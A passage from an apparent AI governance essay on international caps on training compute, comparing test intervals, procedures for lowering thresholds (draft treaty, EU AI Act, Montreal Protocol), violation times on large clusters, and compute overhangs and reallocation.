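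The table sets the conversion times in the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary beside the detection goals in the 2001 edition.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

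Inspectors have to check nuclear material more often the closer it is to being usable in a weapon. A treaty body could likewise test more often as its margin shrinks. If it needs six months to respond and g = 10, it could wait a year for the next test with 1.5 orders of magnitude left, but only three months with 0.75 left. With 0.5 left, it would have to start lowering the cap immediately.

Under the nuclear rule, the detection goal for plutonium metal is about three times the conversion time, so a country could have its bomb parts ready weeks before inspectors were due to notice the diversion. The conversion times themselves are cautious, because they assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. But even where the goal and the conversion time are equal, inspectors may find the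 diversion just as the parts are finished, which leaves other governments no time to respond. The margin for a cap on training compute has to cover the time needed to respond as well as the time needed to detect the danger.

Physics and engineering fix the conversion time, so the IAEA can adjust only how often it inspects. The parties to a cap can also widen the buffer by setting the cap lower. If they can't get a panel to test more than once a year, they can set the cap low enough for the buffer to cover the year between tests.

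Inspectors also have to decide how sure they want to be. The IAEA plans its checks of material accounts with a detection probability of 90% where it wants a high one and 20% where it accepts a low one. It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, because inspectors have to investigate every discrepancy. An AI panel that insisted on so few false alarms would need more tests, and would use up margin while it waited for them. It could instead act provisionally on a weaker sign and restore the old cap if later tests found nothing. Developers would be annoyed by a three-month restriction that proved unnecessary, but waiting those three months for more tests would use up a quarter of an order of magnitude of margin at g = 10.

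### The companies' early test intervals

The nearest precedent in AI comes from safety policies that two companies wrote for themselves in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from post-training and tools. The tests were meant to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of real concern. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in draft that December, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

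Anthropic's buffer was larger than its test interval for the same reason that a cap's margin has to cover both I and R. The test interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute, or 0.60 orders of magnitude, and the buffer was sixfold, or 0.78. A model that tested just below the alarm level could therefore grow by 0.60 orders of magnitude before the next test and still be 0.18 below the level of concern. If effective compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, as in the earlier example, it would cover that remaining 0.18 in five to six weeks.

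Five weeks may be enough for a company, which can run its own tests and stop training the same day, but it wouldn't be enough for a treaty body that has to consult governments. By the same arithmetic, a body that needed six months to respond would have to add 0.85 orders of magnitude to the test interval, for a total buffer of about 1.45 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 28.

Both companies later loosened the link to compute. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger for a full assessment but allowed six months of post-training improvements to accumulate instead of three. It also asked staff to forecast whether further training would change the results before the next round, which is a weaker protection than a fixed buffer. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI tied its tests mainly to the models and products it planned to deploy. Testing at that stage makes sense if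 most of the harm comes from customers using a model, but it would be too late for a cap, since the developer has already trained the model by the time it plans a release.

### How fast existing rules can change

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, change the FLOP thresholds immediately, without asking any government, if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council at first consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

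The emergency power almost eliminates the delay from two of the slowest steps. But its default is wrong, because the old cap returns after a month if the two governments disagree, and the danger point won't have risen by then. The draft doesn't say whether the Director-General can issue the same order again. It would be safer to let the lower cap stand unless both governments voted to lift it. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by giving inspectors the right to refuse individual runs, so either government could keep blocking runs after the order lapsed.

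The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, compared with every five under the main nuclear and biological weapons treaties. At g = 10, three years use up three orders of magnitude. Scher and colleagues concede that the interval may need to be shorter, and their draft also allows thresholds to be changed in other ways. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. At g = 10, that interval would use up less than 0.2 orders of magnitude.

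The EU's AI Act has a procedure for changing its threshold of 10^25 FLOP that could serve as a model for a cap. The European Commission can amend the figure by a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. Article 51, in the text published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, requires this when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. At g = 10, this wait would use up 0.25 to 0.5 orders of magnitude of the margin.

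Getting the Commission to act has been harder. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold dates from 2023. If g has been 10 since then, a training run at the threshold in April 2026 could do what would have taken more than 100 times as much compute in 2023.

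Bertuzzi also reports that tens of models were about to pass the threshold, which creates pressure to raise it. A cap would face similar pressure from developers who could afford a larger run. But the evidence for lowering the cap would come from a panel whose most alarming findings may be secret.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and recommend any changes to the legislature. The yearly review is useful, but the department can't change the 10^26 threshold. Legislators would have to pass another law to do that, and they have no deadline for acting.

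**The Montreal Protocol.** The 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer shows how far international law can go in allowing quick changes. Parties can cut the permitted production of a chemical the treaty already controls through an adjustment, which follows a different procedure from a change to the treaty's rules. Under the *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. The parties first try to reach a consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the rest of the procedure, under which the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice.

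Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to approve. In June 1990 the parties adopted both an amendment and adjustments in London. According to the *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991), the European Community needed to approve only the amendment. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) had already taken effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after the meeting. Counting the six months' notice before the meeting, the adjustments took at least 14 months. A more recent amendment, adopted in Kigali in October 2016, took longer and entered into force for Canada in January 2019, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2019).

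| Procedure | Time counted | Duration | Orders of magnitude at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order in the draft treaty | Order to effect | None | 0 |
| Delegated act under the AI Act | Adoption to effect | 3–6 months | 0.25–0.5 |
| Montreal adjustment, London | Proposal to effect | At least 14 months | 1.2 |
| Montreal amendment, Kigali | Adoption to effect in Canada | 26 months | 2.2 |

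These figures leave out the time it takes to notice a problem. Parties to the Montreal Protocol have to assess their controls only once every four years, and convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. An AI treaty that copied both the four-year interval and the 14-month procedure would need a margin of 5.2 orders of magnitude. The ozone treaty could work slowly because better chemistry didn't make the permitted amount of a chemical ten times as harmful every year.

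The distinction between adjustments and amendments is still worth copying. If the treaty puts the cap in an annex and lets a majority lower it, no parliament has to ratify the new figure. A new kind of rule, such as a limit on how much compute people may use to run a model, would still need an amendment. The parties should therefore write any controls they expect to need into the original treaty, even if some of the limits are at first too high to restrict anyone.

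The voting rule would be harder to transfer. The London Amendment, as published by the UN Environment Programme, requires the two-thirds majority to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others, which protected both groups from being outvoted. The United States and China would probably want stronger protection before they let other countries limit a technology they regard as vital to their security, which is why Scher and colleagues give each of them a veto.

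### Three ways to bring the cap down

The parties could agree at the outset that the cap will fall by a fixed factor every year unless they vote to stop it. A tenfold yearly fall, about 17% a month, would match progress at g = 10. Nobody would have to detect danger or persuade others to lower the cap, so the margin would need to cover only the difference between the scheduled rate and the true rate of progress. If g were 50, the danger point would move toward the cap by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. A margin of two orders of magnitude would last 2.9 years, compared with 14 months under a fixed cap. Unlike a cap indexed to measured efficiency, this one wouldn't depend on a panel's yearly estimate.

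But a schedule lowers the cap regardless of the evidence. If g were only 3, the danger point would fall ninefold in two years while the cap fell a hundredfold, so the cap would be 11 times stricter than the parties had intended. Like an indexed cap, it would also fall low enough for unmonitored clusters to reach, after 16 months if it started at 10^25 FLOP. Governments would be tempted to suspend the schedule well before then, and if they did, they would again have to negotiate every reduction.

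The treaty could let a neutral international board of experts lower the cap by a vote within days of a discovery, but require the governments' consent to raise it. Lowering the cap should be easier than raising it because a cap that is too low for a few months does limited damage, whereas a dangerous model may be impossible to withdraw. The board could also respond to a jump in capability like the one from reasoning models, which no schedule would account for.

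The weakness of this arrangement is that governments may not accept the board's authority. A handful of experts could stop the largest projects of the richest companies, and of governments that consider those projects essential to their defence, on evidence the experts might not be able to publish. A government that thought the board mistaken or captured by a rival could ignore it. Scher and colleagues have their emergency orders expire after 30 days because they worry about overzealous officials imposing misguided restrictions. Requiring the board to publish its criteria in advance would help, and so would a quick right of appeal that kept the lower cap in force during the appeal, but neither would make a great power obey a decision it was determined to reject.

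Ordinary amendment binds a country to a new cap only if that country has agreed to it, so governments are less likely to leave the treaty over the change. But amendment is very slow compared with AI development, and a single important country can refuse. As Scher and colleagues note, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty have never formally amended either one. A cap that depended on this procedure might never change, in which case no margin would be large enough.

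The table compares the margins these procedures need. It assumes yearly tests for the two Montreal procedures, at the speeds of London and Kigali, and quarterly tests with a six-month response for the expert board. The margins do not include the reserve for jumps or the allowance for counting errors.

| Procedure | Years to cover | Margin at g = 10 | Margin at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
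| Adjustment by majority | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Expert vote | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| Tenfold yearly fall, corrected by expert vote | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

The combination in the last row needs the smallest margin because the schedule lowers the cap to keep up with steady progress, and the board can lower it further if progress is unexpectedly fast. The board's job is also easier, since it would have to overrule governments only when progress was faster than they had already agreed to expect. Governments could still use ordinary amendment to raise the cap again or change the rate at which it falls, since delay in those decisions doesn't let anyone train a dangerous system.

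## Violations and unused capacity

Better methods let a developer reach the danger point without breaking any rule. A government or company that breaks the cap doesn't have to wait for them. It only has to keep a large cluster running, and the time it needs is

time = danger point / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s and running at half utilisation, does 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It reaches 10^24 FLOP in about six hours and 10^26 in about 23 days. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the danger point is 10^26, the margin is two orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress at g = 10 would take two years to use up that margin, but a violator with this cluster could cross it in about 23 days.

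| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |

Lowering the cap doesn't increase the computation a violator needs to reach the danger point. It only makes the run illegal sooner. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a run on 100,000 chips exceeds the cap after 2.3 days and reaches the danger point 20.8 days later. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it exceeds the cap after six hours, leaving 22.9 days. Lowering the cap by an order of magnitude offsets a year of algorithmic progress at g = 10, but gives inspectors only two more days' notice of a violation, even if they detect it immediately.

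Algorithmic progress shortens these times too. After a year at g = 10, the danger point has fallen from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and the largest cluster in the table can reach it in two days instead of 23.

### Control of large clusters

Inspectors who visited monthly, as nuclear inspectors aim to do for plutonium metal, could arrive after a 23-day run had finished. A treaty body that needed six months to respond would be far too late. To give it that long, the parties would have to keep every cluster below about 13,000 chips, so that a violator needed six months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A year later, at g = 10, the limit would have to be about 1,300 chips.

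Some proposals already limit computing speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 116 days under the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path*, but could finish in about 12 days under Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. A speed limit works only if nobody can exceed it unnoticed, so it requires the same control of large clusters as the cap does.

The regime Barnett describes would therefore gather all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. This is made easier by the fact that a relatively small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. As a last resort, governments that didn't trust the monitoring could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing AI as well. Barnett also thinks the regime needs a credible threat of consequences for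 violators.

Plan A, a deal between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, shows how far such control might have to go. Each country would put nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them, and its chips would work only while the other kept sending encrypted permission. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, objects that detecting a violation might take days, which could be too long. It also doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because that government would lose its own data centres too.

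### What a wider margin leaves unused

The chips that a cap leaves idle or diverts to other work also make violations quick. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring this overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute, the same unit as the margin. If developers could do a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a cap of 10^25 leaves an overhang of two orders of magnitude and a cap of 10^24 leaves three. Lowering the cap by one order of magnitude therefore adds one to both the margin and the overhang.

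The overhang then grows. Suppose the parties lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP tenfold a year to keep up with g = 10, while a growing stock of chips makes the largest possible run five times as large each year. After two years the cap is 10^22 FLOP and the largest possible run is 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, so the overhang is 6.4 orders of magnitude.

Capabilities wouldn't necessarily jump by the full amount if the cap failed. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models: developers either quickly catch up to where they would have been without the cap, or resume progress at the old pace from where they stopped. It expects the truth to lie somewhere in between. Developers learn from a run of 10^27 FLOP how to do one of 10^28, and revenue from each generation of models helps pay for the next, so a cap interrupts both the learning and the funding.

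The overhang can also make the cap harder to enforce while it lasts. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that the reward for breaking the rule grows, as does the number of people who could break it. The essay also mentions that a limit lasting years may reduce demand for chips and so slow hardware improvement, which would shrink the overhang. This effect would be small in a six-month pause.

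### Overhangs under other limits

Other ways of slowing AI down have overhangs too. Larsen and colleagues compare limits on pretraining loss with two alternatives. Compute reallocation moves chips from research that makes AI more capable to other work, such as serving customers. A deployment delay makes companies wait before using a new model for AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a version in which the model must have finished training at least nine months before it is used this way.

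| Limit | What builds up unused | What a company would do if the limit ended |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Better training methods | Train a new model with them |
| Compute reallocation | Chips doing other work | Move the chips back to research |
| Deployment delay | Finished models more capable than those in use | Put the models to work |

Models held back by a delay could come into use fastest, since they are already trained. Unused methods take longer to apply, though Larsen and colleagues think a company that broke a loss limit might use them to return close to its original path. Unlike chips, which stay where inspectors can count them, methods can also leak.

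Under a cap on training compute, the overhang at first consists mainly of chips, plus any methods that help only in larger runs, because developers can use other better methods immediately in runs below the cap. If the parties keep lowering the cap to match algorithmic progress, permitted models stop improving, and the better methods build up much as they would under a loss limit.

### When an overhang does net harm

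Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. By Forethought's figures, Plan A would stop software progress in about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The stock of chips would keep growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times as fast.

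If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. The deal would have given the world three more years before the explosion but shortened the explosion by eleven and a half months. Counting only time, it would have done net harm if a month during the explosion were worth more than about three months before it. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day, and the break-even point would be about ten months.

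A ratio of three isn't implausible. AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable near the end, when researchers can study more powerful models and governments better understand what they face. So a limit could do more harm than good if it collapses after a few years, and the case for it is much stronger if it lasts a decade.

Speed also brings dangers that a count of months leaves out. Forethought fears that a single project could reach superintelligence in a week, and that rivals expecting this would be tempted to move first. How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to cause extinction anyway, making it faster would add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion and the risk of extinction were 10%, the accumulated chips could raise the risk considerably.

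Forethought leans towards freezing the stock of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved too dangerous, but they would be reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. For a training cap, a frozen stock of chips limits the overhang and stops violators from getting faster, but better software keeps lowering the danger point. Forethought concedes that software is also more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

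AI Impacts notes that an overhang doesn't matter under a limit that is stable and that nobody can evade, because developers never get to use it. Larsen and colleagues also point to cases in which governments lift the limit gradually. In the earlier example, training compute grew fivefold a year before the cap, and g was 10. If g stays at 10, a cap that rises threefold a year still keeps progress slower than it was before the cap. At that rate, it would take just over six years to use up an overhang of three orders of magnitude, provided that the largest possible run stopped growing.

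Each increase in the cap also reduces the margin, so the parties could safely raise it only if safety research had made larger runs acceptable. The treaty should set out from the start how the cap will rise, because a limit that expires on a fixed date with nothing to replace it makes the jump that critics fear more likely.

### Limiting research compute instead

Some of the same researchers would focus less on limiting the size of single training runs and more on limiting the compute that companies spend on research, because a training cap leaves most research compute untouched. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* acknowledges that the usual estimate, a tenth of compute for final training runs, rests mainly on data from one company in one year.

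In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, have an auditor check the figures, and then cap the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety and other research with little effect on capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

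The estimate is plausible. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to its old level in just over a year. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which progress eventually depends on the growth of compute, capabilities would end up about a year behind their old path.

At g = 10, a year's delay would let the parties set a cap ten times higher and keep it for the same time. The benefit could be larger if the slowdown lasted. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

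(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With labour unchanged, a 4.3-fold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 1.9. At g = 10, a margin of two orders of magnitude would then last 3.8 years instead of two. The parties would have to lower the cap about 70-fold to get the same time from a wider margin alone. Tadepalli also calculates that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, once one allows for the extra research compute that faster researchers would need. METR guessed 80%. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would affect more of the acceleration than METR's guess implies.

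Reallocation is harder to audit than a training cap, because an auditor must sort everything a company does into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't, rather than count the operations in one run. Larsen and Dean admit that the line is hard to define. On the proposal's website, they argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported the allowed 15% could be using 21%, or 1.4 times the limit. A training cap with research restrictions would need some of the same auditing, though. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any restriction on the inputs to AI research needs it, because somebody could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

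Moving compute to customers may also enlarge the overhang, because a company can spend what customers pay on more chips. Using more compute for safety research might help more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that takes compute from customers for safety research, most of it early on. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. These results depend on an assumed relationship between safety research and risk, so they are weak evidence about the true odds, but they do suggest that how diverted compute is used can matter as much as the delay.

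A deployment delay is the other main alternative. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a delay or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the delay slows it more in the long term.

Reallocation is most useful before a treaty exists. Companies could begin without one, and if negotiations took two years, a year's delay would offset half of the margin lost in that time. Larsen and Dean say the delay would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

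A cap on the share of chips used for research can't replace a limit on single runs. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could still use 150,000 of them for research, and if it put them all into one run, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore keeps a training cap as a backstop, and that cap would still need a margin below the danger point.
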